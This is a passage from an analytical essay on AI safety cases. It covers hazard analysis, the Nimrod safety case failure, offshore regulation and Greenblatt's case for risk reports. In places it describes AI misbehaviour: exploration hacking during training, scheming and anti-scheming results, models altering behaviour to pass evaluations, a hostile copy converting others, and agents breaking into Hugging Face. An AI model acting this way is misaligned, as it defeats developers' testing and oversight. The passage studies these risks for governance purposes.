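The four claims need different kinds of evidence. Experts can judge which abilities an attacker would need, and tests can show whether the model has them. Forecasts of how much users will improve the model after release are relevant to the fourth claim. Buhl and colleagues also count mathematical proofs and records of plans and procedures as evidence. They regard the safety case as a way for a developer to combine all this evidence into one judgement. System cards, the reports companies publish with new models, tend to contain much of the same material, but readers have to work out how much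 each piece contributes.

They also argue that a rule requiring a particular test stays in force after the test has stopped distinguishing dangerous models from harmless ones. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues holds only within stated limits. The developer allows for a year of improvement from better prompting and tools, and for a certain amount of further training. Once the model exceeds either allowance, the developer must write a new safety case. The developer also checks its assumptions after release. If the safety case relies on the model refusing a certain share of harmful requests, someone has to measure the actual share.

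The idea that a regulator should set the goal and let the operator decide how to meet it is much older than frontier AI. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the British nuclear industry, which adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The reasoning was that operators know their plants better than the regulator, and that detailed rules fall behind in a fast-changing industry.

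Buhl and colleagues don't think this reasoning holds everywhere. It holds where experts can't say which precautions will work, where developers know much more than regulators, and where the companies are few and rich enough to bear the cost of individual review. They judge that frontier AI mostly meets these conditions. Regulators could still set rules for well-understood dangers, and could turn good practice from safety cases into rules for less advanced models as the frontier moves on. (Feakins and colleagues object to a similar proposal to harden safety cases into fixed standards.)

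### Clearer thinking by the people who write

AISI also uses safety cases to plan research. In 2024 it said it would sketch them for models more advanced than any that then existed, with a focus on loss of control. Pfau (2025), a member of AISI's alignment team, describes in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* how the team breaks a broad safety claim into smaller problems that researchers can work on in parallel, and judges proposed solutions by both proofs and experiments. One of these problems is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain behaviours during training so that training can't reinforce them. A list of existing tests would be a poor guide to such problems, because nobody has a good test for them yet.

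Joshua Clymer, the lead author of an early paper on AI safety cases, expects "most of the value" of safety cases to come from clearer thinking by researchers (Wehner 2026, *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*). Some faults are too rare to appear in an evaluation but common enough to appear in use. Clymer imagines a future model with a very small chance of becoming hostile to people. One copy does, and it soon turns the other copies hostile by repeating the argument that convinced it. He thinks developers could hardly rule this out by testing the model's behaviour, or even by examining its internals. He now believes they will need to run a diverse set of models whose faults are unlikely to coincide, and he says he wouldn't be considering this if he hadn't tried to work out a comprehensive safety case.

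This is one researcher's account of his own thinking, and Clymer prefers risk reports as a near-term policy, but the example is still good evidence of how the benefit could arise. An engineer who has to conclude that a million running copies are safe must ask about faults that the tests can't detect, which someone who only runs the tests has no particular reason to do. But the benefit goes to whoever does the reasoning. If a company hands the writing to a consultant or to one of its own models, the engineers who choose the tests and the training data will miss much of it.

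### The safety engineers' objection

Safety engineers who support safety cases want a stricter version. Feakins and colleagues, at the University of York, argue that the AI literature uses the term but leaves out much of the practice. They use a comparison with aircraft engines to criticize safety cases that developers write only after a model is finished.

They note that researchers justify safety cases for AI partly by pointing to their use in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries. They argue that this is a reason to copy the method only if developers copy the parts that matter, including those that shape the design. This is a fair criticism of any appeal to the record of other industries, which is itself disputed. It doesn't affect the other reasons that Buhl and colleagues give, since the burden of proof and the visible inferences would be worth having even if no other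 industry had used a safety case.

Several decisions that matter for a frontier model come long before release. The developer chooses how to reward the model and which texts to train it on, and so whether it sees detailed material on weapons. The developer may also choose an architecture that performs better but reasons in a form people can't read, one of the examples Feakins and colleagues give. Tests of the finished model may find nothing wrong even though the developer has lost a way to monitor the model later.

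*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) examines each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and also concludes that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often do not align with established frameworks and may undermine them.

### Starting from hazards

Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to be based on hazard analysis. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. Engineers describe the system and its setting, list the hazards, and try to remove each one. Where they can't, they reduce the probability or severity of the harm. They keep a hazard log, a running record of each hazard and the actions needed to address it. The person responsible then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

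In their example, a model can help with weapons because its training data included relevant texts, and developers can't remove all of them from data on that scale. Developers therefore train the model on human feedback to refuse requests for such help. That method is imperfect, so they add deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Some risk remains, and so do side effects, such as the tendency of models trained on human feedback to flatter their users. Someone has to accept the remaining risk and the side effects or ask for more work.

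The example is close to a list of measures, because it doesn't estimate how much risk each measure removes. Feakins and colleagues get closer to what they want when they cite a result from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research. The two organisations reported that deliberative alignment cut the rate of scheming, meaning covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend, from over 10% to under 1%. A developer could record "anti-scheming training completed" on a checklist, but in a safety case it would have to defend the remaining rate and address how the tested situations compare with real ones.

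The method has trouble with the largest harms. If a model has any chance of causing human extinction and engineers treat that harm as infinitely severe, the risk is infinite however small the chance. Feakins and colleagues suggest the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the responsible person stop when the burden of further measures would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. But if the harm is infinite, no burden is out of proportion to reducing the risk, so the principle gives no stopping point. Decision-makers would first have to give the harm a finite weight or set a maximum acceptable probability.

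Hazard analysis is meant to guard against paper safety by starting during design, when engineers can still make changes in response to what they find. An argument written in the last week before a release comes too late to change the design.

### How the BIG Argument puts process evidence to work

Habli and colleagues, also based at York, have published a template called BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") that shows how this would look. A writer using it makes connected arguments at several levels. The top level concerns ethics, including who benefits from the system and who bears the risk. The next covers the whole system in which the model operates, including the people who oversee it. The level below that covers the models themselves, with separate patterns for single-purpose and general-purpose models.

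The engineers of a satellite system that detects wildfires start with two hazards. The emergency services might miss a fire, or they might go to one that doesn't exist. The engineers derive three requirements from the first hazard. The system must place a fire within 200 metres of its true position, alert the services within three hours of the fire starting, and identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures. To address the second hazard, the system must raise no more false alarms than the current service, which averages 52 a month. The 95% figure would be only a test score without this argument, which lets a reader see which harm the figure is supposed to prevent and object that missing one fire in twenty is too many.

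The template for single-purpose models calls for claims and evidence at six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Habli and colleagues illustrate the learning stage with a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of the drugs is a vasopressor, which raises blood pressure, and a sudden change in its dose can seriously harm the patient. The researchers therefore checked how often the trained model recommended changing the dose by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute from one dose to the next. It did so in 756 of 2,160 cases (35%), compared with 3% for doctors in the same cases.

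The researchers then gave the model information about the relative change in dose and added a penalty of λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0) to the training loss. The penalty applies only to changes above 0.75 and grows in proportion to the excess. After retraining, the model recommended large changes in 8% of the cases.

This illustrates what safety engineers mean by safety through design. The researchers identified a hazard, measured it, changed how the model learned, and measured again. If the hospital had only a record of the model passing a final test, it wouldn't know that the first version failed or why the second did better. The full record also shows the limits of the evidence. Eight per cent is still more than twice the doctors' rate, and the researchers used past cases, so the figures don't show that patients would do better. A hospital would have to accept the remaining risk or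 ask for another round of changes and testing.

The example only partly carries over to frontier models. The researchers knew which behaviour to penalise and had a numerical measure of it, whereas developers of general-purpose models often have neither. Habli and colleagues admit that designing for safety is "perhaps one of the hardest objectives" for frontier AI, given how companies build it. They suggest applying it mainly to the particular products and settings where a model is used. For abilities that are worrying in any setting, such as hiding behaviour during tests, they want high confidence that the model doesn't show them. But their pattern for general-purpose models adapts a scheme from Clymer's paper, which is part of the literature that Feakins and colleagues criticise. Feakins and colleagues' own diagram for a frontier model covers two hazardous events, draws its evidence from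 published research, and doesn't make the case for any actual model. So the stricter version has worked examples for narrow systems but only outlines for the systems the frameworks cover.

### How far the two sides really differ

Buhl and colleagues and the York engineers disagree less about product-based and process-based evidence than they first appear to. Buhl and colleagues put outcomes first, while the York engineers want records of design decisions in the argument. But Buhl and colleagues also describe a safety case as a living document that developers should begin during development, so that safety is built into the design "rather than tagged on at the end". The York engineers also do not claim that a good process makes a system safe regardless of test results.

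The AISI researchers have also partly shifted their position. In *Safety Cases* (2025), Hilton, Buhl and colleagues explain how safety cases could support companies' commitments, and list open questions. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that this work covers steps developers can take during training and the risk assessment underlying a safety case. It also discusses how far current training methods reward deceptive behaviour, a question about process. According to a 2025 AISI report quoted by Habli and colleagues, safety cases should cover "more than just the technical system".

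Two disagreements remain. Feakins and colleagues read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments from a company's organisation and training culture matter only for systems of low capability. They think the reverse is more plausible, since safety depends more on the people around a model when the model is more capable and more opaque. They also object to splitting the work into parts such as a "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the others. Hilton and colleagues' approach has a practical advantage here, because a company has to decide whether to start a training run months before it can say anything about release, and it needs an argument at that time. OpenAI's proposed guidelines of September 2026 apply to individual training runs for this reason. But if the work is split, there is a danger that nobody combines the parts, and four stages with 95% confidence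 in each would leave 19% doubt, the same as the four claims above.

How the models behave may settle much of the dispute. Buhl and colleagues expect that capable systems may change their behaviour to pass evaluations. Tests of the finished model would then lose much of their value, and a developer would need evidence from the model's internals or from how it was trained. That is a strong reason to accept the York engineers' demand. But the demand is harder for AI developers to meet than for aircraft manufacturers, who can usually explain why a design decision makes an engine safer. AI developers, as Buhl and colleagues note, don't yet understand the mechanisms inside their models, so they often can't say how much a given training decision contributed to safety.

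### What a completed step is worth

On the stricter version, completed steps are necessary evidence, and the writer has to work out how much each one supports the conclusion. Suppose a company has tested a model for weapons knowledge and found none. Before the test, its experts thought there was a 20% chance that the model had the knowledge. The test never raises a false alarm, but it catches the knowledge only half the time, because the model might hide it or the testers might ask badly. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the knowledge, and 100 of those would pass, along with all 800 that lack it. So 100 of the 900 models that pass, or about 11%, would have the knowledge.

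Suppose the company also removed weapons-related texts from the training data, and has good reason to think that this cut the initial chance to 2%. Out of 1,000 models, 20 would have the knowledge, and 10 of those would pass along with the 980 harmless ones, so about 1% of the models that pass are dangerous. The test and its result are the same in both cases, but given the record of the earlier filtering, the chance that a passing model is dangerous is about eleven times lower.

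A checklist would have one tick for the filter and one for the test, without showing that the filter affects what the test result means. The writer of a safety case has to explain where the 2% came from. The company might have trained one small model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data and compared them, or sampled the filtered data to see what was left. If it did neither, it has only a record that the filter ran, and it should be about as confident in the model as it would be from the test alone.

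## The view that safety cases turn into paperwork

Opponents of a safety case requirement look at what organisations did when a regulation obliged them to write a safety case, while supporters describe what a careful writer would do. The opponents' main example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, because an independent inquiry reconstructed how its safety case went wrong and who let it pass.

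### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. The fire started in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

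Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during the refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct, according to the executive summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The manufacturers had fitted the duct in about 1969, added equipment to it in about 1979 and installed permanent refuelling gear in about 1989. These three design flaws were therefore between about 17 and 37 years old when the aircraft caught fire.

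Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft, so that someone would find and reduce potentially catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave concluded that doing this work with proper skill and care would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss.

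BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fatal hazard, H73, carried both labels. For many of the open or unclassified hazards, BAE Systems offered only a vague recommendation of further work. Haddon-Cave found that at the 2004 handover meetings the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left in this state. The ministry's team later rated H73 "Tolerable".

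H73 was on the list, although Haddon-Cave often describes the safety case as having missed the key dangers. Nobody had assessed it properly, but a careful reader of the file would have found the fatal hazard there with no assessment attached. Supporters expect a safety case to make gaps visible. This one did so to a degree, but the people who could have acted on the gap didn't look.

### Why nobody stopped it

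The ministry's team had a relatively junior person manage the project without adequate supervision, and it did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports, and sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place in a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods at RAF Kinloss did not help write the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

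The customer and the independent adviser added almost nothing to what BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had told them. An outsider would still have been reassured to see that the manufacturer had analysed the aircraft, the customer had accepted the analysis, and the adviser had signed. The last two checks gave people confidence without giving them information, which Rae and Alexander call probative blindness, and here it arose from writing and approving a safety case.

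The people involved also assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the job as a search for old design documents that would confirm it. A long record is evidence of safety, but weak evidence about rare failures. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* repeats the inquiry's point that the space shuttle Challenger could have been called safe on its past incidents alone the day before it broke up. The Nimrod's record wasn't clean either. In November 2004 a duct in the same hot-air system ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, and nobody worked out what this meant for the safety case.

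Some critics go further than Haddon-Cave did. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe, and presents the Nimrod's safety case as a major contributor to the accident. Haddon-Cave counted it as one of seven factors that combined over three decades. Others included the original design, a history of fuel leaks that alarmed nobody, heavier flying, the age of the aircraft, and cuts and reorganisation at the ministry. The branch that supported the fleet had a target of cutting its costs by 20% in five years.

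The same overstretched people would probably not have paid more attention to a checklist, but it would not have given them a thick document in which the manufacturer vouched for the aircraft. Haddon-Cave thought military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because documents like that lulled people into a false sense of security.

### Faults well beyond one aircraft

One disaster can't show how often safety cases fail, since investigators looked at this safety case only because it ended badly. Haddon-Cave's list of a dozen shortcomings in British military safety cases generally is more useful to the critics, though in the speech he does not say how many cases had each one.

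Writers produced long, repetitive documents in obscure language, often to justify an invoice, and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Project teams routinely hired consultants who might never have seen the aircraft, at a cost out of proportion to the risks, and left out the operators and maintainers who knew it best. For older aircraft, the writers collected decades-old design papers and described the machine as designed, ignoring the effects of age. They wrote to satisfy the regulation and tended to reach the answer the customer wanted. Auditors then examined the process but not the argument, and the finished document went unused.

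The same complaints had already come from the railways. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster led Britain to require safety cases offshore. About a decade after that inquiry, the judge investigated a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. An assistant chief inspector of railways told him that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". A former inspector said that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Cullen himself warned of a tendency for safety cases to become bureaucratic.

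The faults also persisted after the reforms. Haddon-Cave (2009), in a public statement titled *Nimrod Review*, noted with approval that two months after the review appeared, the Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of its 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and a new independent regulator. Yet the regulator's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* (Military Aviation Authority, 2018 or later) concedes that "all too often" a safety case is a store of evidence with nothing linking it to the claim. The authority had good reason to report success, so this admission is more credible than the same remark from a critic. The manual gives no count, however, so the share of military safety cases that amounted to paperwork remains unknown.

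### Looking for support and finding it

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases can turn into paperwork without laziness or bad faith. She attributes this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and to read unclear evidence in its favour. Engineers asked to show that a system is safe will collect evidence that it is, but they would look in different places if asked to show that it is unsafe. She therefore wants reviewers to try to show that the system is unsafe.

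A small calculation shows how much the direction of the search can matter. Suppose a company has 20 tests available. A safe system passes each test 95% of the time and an unsafe one 60% of the time, and before testing the system has a 20% chance of being unsafe.

In one company, an engineer chooses ten of the tests in advance and the system passes all ten. A safe system would pass all ten about 60% of the time, and an unsafe one about 0.6% of the time, so the result lowers the chance that the system is unsafe from 20% to about 0.25%.

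At another company, an engineer runs all 20 tests and reports only ten that the system passed. A safe system would almost always pass at least ten, but an unsafe one would do so 87% of the time. The safety case therefore lowers the chance that the system is unsafe only from 20% to about 18%.

A safe system would typically fail one of the 20 tests and an unsafe one eight, but the safety cases for both can contain the same ten passes. Readers can't tell the two cases apart unless they know which tests the writer left out. An engineer asked to show that the system was unsafe would have started with the failures. A reviewer should therefore first ask for a list of everything the company tried.

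Few engineers would knowingly hide results, and bias usually comes from smaller decisions. An engineer might rerun a failed test because the set-up looked wrong but not recheck the set-up of a test that passed, or might stop testing once the results look as expected. Each decision is easy to defend, but together they have much the same effect as choosing which results to report.

In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson, a former North Sea regulator, accepts that Leveson makes important points about confirmation bias. But he objects that she neglects the remedy already used in the British and Australian offshore regimes, where a regulator rigorously challenges each safety case. He adds that detailed rules face the same difficulty of proof, because whoever writes them is in effect promising that people who follow them will be safe.

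Wilkinson's point about rules is fair, and it counts against simply replacing safety cases with a longer rulebook. But his main reply doesn't reduce the writer's bias and relies on the reviewer to correct it. The independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case hadn't read the reports. Leveson and Wilkinson agree that somebody has to challenge the argument, but they differ on how far a regime can count on that happening.

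Leveson also uses "safety case" to mean only an argument that a system is safe. Her criticism therefore applies less strongly to a document whose writer must present the evidence both for and against the system's safety.

### How a developer could get there

A frontier AI developer's safety cases could become mere paperwork without anyone deciding to mislead. Suppose a law requires a safety case before each release, and the company has announced a launch date. The person writing the safety case has to get it approved in time, and their manager considers the job done when someone signs it.

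By then the company has trained the model. Training it again would take months, so the writer can hardly conclude that the company should have made it differently, and instead looks for reasons to accept the awkward findings. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York whose list of traps Haddon-Cave recommends, calls the result an "Apologetic Safety Case", in which the writer admits that part of the system doesn't work as intended and then explains why this is all right. Kelly and his colleague John McDermid also told the inquiry that reconstructing a safety case afterwards, when engineers should have written it during development, is counter-productive.

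The engineers who understand the model are already busy with its successor, so the company has consultants, a compliance team or an AI system write the safety case. They know the format and may start from a template, but they don't know which result surprised the people who ran the test. A larger budget doesn't solve this. Human Factors 101 puts the consultancy fees for the second Nimrod safety case at more than £3 million.

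The reviewer then receives 400 pages and has two weeks. That is enough time to check that every claim has some evidence, but not to repeat an evaluation or question the engineers at length. Diagrams can make matters worse. Safety engineers often draw the argument in goal structuring notation, a chart in which boxes and arrows connect the top claim to the evidence. Haddon-Cave had seen charts that were yards long, and warned that people take false comfort from complexity. Kelly adds that safety cases need people who can challenge assumptions as well as people who can write, and that the challengers are too often missing. If a well-formatted document passes, the next writer learns that reviewers look at format.

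After release, users find new ways to get dangerous help from the model, and the company connects it to new tools. Revising the safety case would reopen the approval, so nobody who benefits from the release has a reason to suggest it. Investigators who consult the safety case after an incident therefore find an outdated description of the system.

Each step in this story makes sense to the person who takes it, so good intentions are a poor defence. Requirements can still make some of the steps harder. OpenAI's September guidelines include a written dissent, which addresses the lack of a challenger, and a plan for pausing runs, which addresses the neglect of revisions. However, the dissenter works for the same company and faces the same launch date.

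### Better safety cases, or none

Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and recommended that the ministry keep them but make them short, proportionate and easy to understand. The armed services and their regulator, rather than industry, would write them, with a major role for front-line maintainers and operators.

Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", to remind everyone that the purpose is to manage risk and not to assume safety. This followed advice from McDermid and Kelly, who wanted writers to argue that the risks are under control and say where more work is needed, and to avoid claiming that the system is safe. The new name does not seem to have been widely adopted. The Military Aviation Authority still uses "Safety Case" in its manual, and defines it as a compelling argument that a system "is safe for a given application".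 This definition is very close to the one in the AI literature, and it keeps the wording that Haddon-Cave thought encouraged writers to assume the system was safe.

Calling the document a risk case might not have changed much, because a writer who wants quick approval has the same incentives under either name. A rule that accepts an unfavourable conclusion as a proper result, rather than a failure by the writer, might make a difference.

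Wilkinson replies differently, calling the Nimrod "a seriously flawed safety case model" and saying that experienced practitioners already know Leveson's recommendations and have mostly put them into effect in mature regimes such as Britain's. But if defenders dismiss every bad example as not a proper safety case regime, no evidence could count against safety cases. Legislators would be imposing the requirement on real companies with deadlines, so they need to know what such companies usually produce. The critics have the stronger argument on this point, although Wilkinson is right that one military regime under heavy cuts shouldn't be used to judge all the others.

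The advice to write safety cases in-house is harder to apply to AI. It rests partly on crews' and mechanics' knowledge of how people really use an aircraft, and partly on the crews' motive to make it safe, since they fly in it. Lord Cullen made the same assumption offshore, where he wanted the people a failure would directly affect to organise safety. At an AI company, the staff who know a model best are not the people most likely to suffer if someone uses it to build a weapon, and they may gain a good deal from its release. Writing in-house would still draw on their knowledge, but the motive to make the model safe would have to come from somewhere else.

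### The offshore record

The North Sea is the usual example of safety cases working. On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha platform and killed 167 people. Cullen's inquiry led to regulations in 1992 that required the operator of each installation to produce a safety case. In *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, Zotov (2021) gives the common account that major accidents used to recur but have ceased since the regime began. Leveson, by contrast, wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, "have experienced much higher accident rates".

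Zotov gives no figures for his claim. Wilkinson points out that Leveson gives no source for hers and that published North Sea data don't support it. But the statistics he cites begin only in the late 1990s, several years after the regime started, so they can't show whether accidents became rarer when it began. Wilkinson also has a stake in the answer, because he worked for the British offshore regulator from 1991 to 2001, partly on developing the regime, and then became the main designer of the Australian regulator.

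Better records would be of limited help because disasters on this scale are rare. Suppose they happen at random, once every 20 years on average, and safety cases make no difference. There would still be about a 37% chance of 20 years without a disaster after a reform, and about an 18% chance of 34 years without one, the time from 1992 to 2026. It would take 60 years without a disaster for chance to become an unlikely explanation by the usual 5% standard.

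Governments tend to introduce reforms just after a disaster, which also biases comparisons of the periods before and after. Under the same assumptions, the 20 years up to and including the disaster that prompted a reform contain two disasters on average, while the 20 years after the reform contain one. A reform that did nothing would therefore appear to halve the number of disasters.

Other changes came at the same time as safety cases. Cullen wanted detailed rules alongside them, and regulators in Britain and Australia have kept both, so any improvement could come from either. Platforms also differ widely in design and operator. Wilkinson gives this variety as a reason one rulebook could not have worked, but it also makes it hard to find groups of platforms to compare fairly. Researchers can't use injury rates as a proxy for disaster risk because, as he notes, a company's rate of lost-time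 injuries doesn't track its risk of a major accident. A useful study would need records of some event that happens often and tends to precede disasters, perhaps large gas leaks, going back to before the regime began.

### What studies of safety cases have found

Vectra Group's 2003 literature review of the perceived benefits and drawbacks of the British regime is the most direct study in this debate. Wilkinson quotes its main findings. The review found "good support" for the view that the regulations improved how companies identify and control hazards, mostly because companies had to review their operations systematically, some for the first time. Views on whether the regime improved safety culture were mixed but generally positive. Some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost, and in one or two instances the cost might have made it uneconomic to continue operating.

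These findings are about perceptions, and many of the people who held them had written, bought or approved safety cases themselves. Nobody in the review compared accident rates. If the benefit comes from thinking about hazards systematically for the first time, it is probably largest with the first safety case and shrinks as writers begin to copy the last one. This fits the British record, in which a respected reform became routine over ten or twenty years. If the benefit does shrink this way, early enthusiasm is weak evidence of what a requirement will produce later.

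North Sea safety cases have since grown so long that companies pay to have them shortened. DNV's *The problem with safety cases* reports that its consultants cut several from about 1,000 pages to about 300. DNV sells this service, so it has a reason to emphasize the problem, but few workers can have read a 1,000-page document about their own platform. People in the industry also complain that the process once challenged how operators designed and ran their platforms but is now largely a matter of ticking boxes.

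Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who belong to the research community that promotes safety cases, say there is little empirical evidence about their benefits and treat some of the objections as plausible. Wilkinson concedes that there have been few rigorous studies.

So we cannot tell from the data whether safety case regimes have reduced or increased major accidents. Anyone who proposes requiring safety cases for AI because of their record elsewhere is relying on expert judgement. Critics who cite the Nimrod have better evidence of how safety cases fail than of how often they fail.

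### How much of this has happened in AI

The view that frontier AI safety cases turn into paperwork is still largely a prediction. Developers have published few safety cases for real models. Outside researchers have reviewed one by Google DeepMind, but a single example can't establish a pattern. Google's framework sends safety cases to an internal body, so outsiders would not know if they had become routine paperwork. Critics' predictions and supporters' hopes rest on much the same experience in other industries.

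Some conditions at AI companies resemble those around the Nimrod. Google's safety cases, for instance, come when most of a model's design is already settled. Reviewers could also assume that a system is safe anyway, as people did with the Nimrod. A new model has no record of its own, but its predecessor may have served millions of people for a year without a known disaster, and a tired reviewer could treat that as a reason to skim the new model's safety case. That record would be especially weak evidence if the new model can do something no earlier model could.

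AI companies, however, don't have to search through 30-year-old drawings, because the engineers who trained the model usually still work there and can explain their choices. Safety cases are also new to these companies, and if the Vectra findings carry over, they should learn the most from their first ones.

Outsiders could test the forecast if they knew, for each safety case, when the writing started, whether the authors had worked on the model, which claims were still open at approval, and what the company changed after the next jailbreak or incident. The Nimrod safety case would have done badly on all four counts in 2005, a year before the fire. Companies have published this information for almost no frontier models.

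## The view that risk reports serve better

Leveson's worry about confirmation bias applies to anyone who has to argue that a system is safe. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has the same worry about frontier AI. He would have each company publish a risk report instead of a safety case, and he doesn't mind if the report gives no numerical estimate of the risk.

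The report he has in mind covers the whole company, while a safety case usually covers one model. The writers would say whether the company kept its safety commitments, list incidents such as misbehaving models and security breaches, interview employees about the dangers they see, and point out risks that the evidence can't rule out. Readers should learn nearly everything insiders know that is relevant to the risk. Because some passages would have to stay secret, the company would publish its rules for cutting text. Outsiders with no financial tie to the company would read the uncut version and comment on the cuts and the risk. Ideally, outsiders would also write the report, with the same access as employees.

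### What the assignment does to the writer

Greenblatt thinks researchers reason worse when their task is to explain why a model is safe. He expects this to be severe at AI companies, because a company would probably carry on even if the argument failed, and would press the writer to make it look good. He also expects staff to look less hard for signs of danger. He admits that risk reports would come under pressure too, but a writer whose job is to set out the best arguments on both sides can more easily defend a paragraph that is awkward for the company to a manager.

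He is also concerned about timing. Companies rush to release models, so they will tend to do a hasty, poor job on any document that can block a release. Much of the danger may also arise before release, while a company uses a new model internally. A company could instead publish risk reports on a fixed schedule.

He similarly worries that some researchers build tests that would support a safety case if the model passed but would change nobody's plans if it failed. Suppose a team spends three months building a simulated office to see whether a model sabotages its colleagues' code. If the model behaves, the result goes into the safety case. If it doesn't, managers call the simulation unrealistic and release the model on the planned date. The test reassures the company but doesn't affect its decision. Greenblatt would rather fund tests that could produce evidence of danger clear enough to persuade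 outsiders, or that show which safeguard works better.

This criticizes how the company would treat the result. The simulated office would still be worth building at a company that had bound itself to delay after a failure, and a law could require that delay. Greenblatt concedes that someone much more optimistic about regulation than he is might reach a different conclusion.

### Why he thinks high assurance is out of reach

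In early 2025 Greenblatt gave a company less than a 20% chance of producing a "high-assurance" safety case if it builds AI within four years that outperforms top human experts at practically all mental work. A high-assurance case shows that the company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, and he suggested a ceiling of about 0.25% on that risk over the company's lifetime.

One obstacle is security, since the company would have to protect the model from the most capable states' best hackers. The other is scheming. Greenblatt thinks advanced models may well scheme and that current tests can't rule it out. He thought there was about a 15% chance that the evidence would turn out very favourable, and even then he could imagine lowering his estimate only to about 3%, which is twelve times his ceiling.

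The company could try to close the gap with a control argument, which holds that safeguards would prevent disaster even if the model were scheming. Cutting the risk to a quarter would leave 0.75%, three times the ceiling, and cutting it to a tenth would leave 0.3%, still slightly too much. Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that a fourfold reduction is infeasible at a tolerable cost, and perhaps a 40% chance that a tenfold reduction is.

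All these figures are one person's judgement, but they rest on a useful distinction between a model being harmless and a company being able to show it. A company might reasonably think its model has an 80% chance of being harmless, yet be unable to raise that figure even if the model is harmless. If five companies are each in that position, about four of the five models are harmless, but none of the companies can write an adequate safety case, so a strict requirement would hold back all five.

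Buhl and colleagues would accept that result, since they think a developer that can't make the argument shouldn't deploy. Greenblatt expects the companies to go ahead regardless, and he doubts that the more responsible ones should stop on their own. He therefore focuses on which document does the most good while development continues. The two sides could agree on how much risk is too much and still differ on the requirement, because they disagree about what companies will do.

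### Political will, and what the critics concede

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks AI safety researchers spend too much effort on scenarios in which companies accept expensive and inconvenient precautions. Company staff have little reason to reveal how short a delay their employer would tolerate, because doing so would make the company look reckless. Safety advocates outside the companies don't like to discuss cheap precautions for fear of lowering expectations. He thinks safety cases therefore get more attention than their prospects deserve.

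Shlegeris also questions the comparison with engineering. An aircraft is hard to make safe because it has a huge number of parts, but engineers understand each one. An AI system may have few parts, but one of them is a model that nobody understands and that may be working against the people overseeing it. He has since conceded that a safety case doesn't have to treat the model as an adversary if its developers can show that it isn't one.

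His argument about political will depends on when it is made. OpenAI published its guidelines for training runs two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so a bad enough incident can change what a company says it will accept.

Clymer expects safety cases to sharpen researchers' thinking, but he still calls risk reports the better framing for the near term. Safety cases take more work and put stricter conditions on development, which makes them harder to pass into law. He would avoid the term "safety case" in the United States because people there associate it with hundreds of pages and slow reviews. He thinks companies could write comprehensive safety cases for today's models, but that the drawbacks of publishing them outweigh the benefits.

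Clymer is also more hopeful than Greenblatt about what a safety case could eventually show. He thinks developers with a couple of years for careful research could become more than 95% confident that a superintelligent system is safe. They would start with a system they trust on tasks similar to those they have checked, use it to build a stronger one and check that it is safe, and repeat. But 5% doubt is twenty times Greenblatt's ceiling, so Clymer could be right even if Greenblatt is right about high assurance.

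Greenblatt concedes much to supporters of safety case requirements. He agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof. He wants them to announce when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety, and he suggests that they might include a safety case in the risk report for reviewers to criticise.

### Anthropic's pilot

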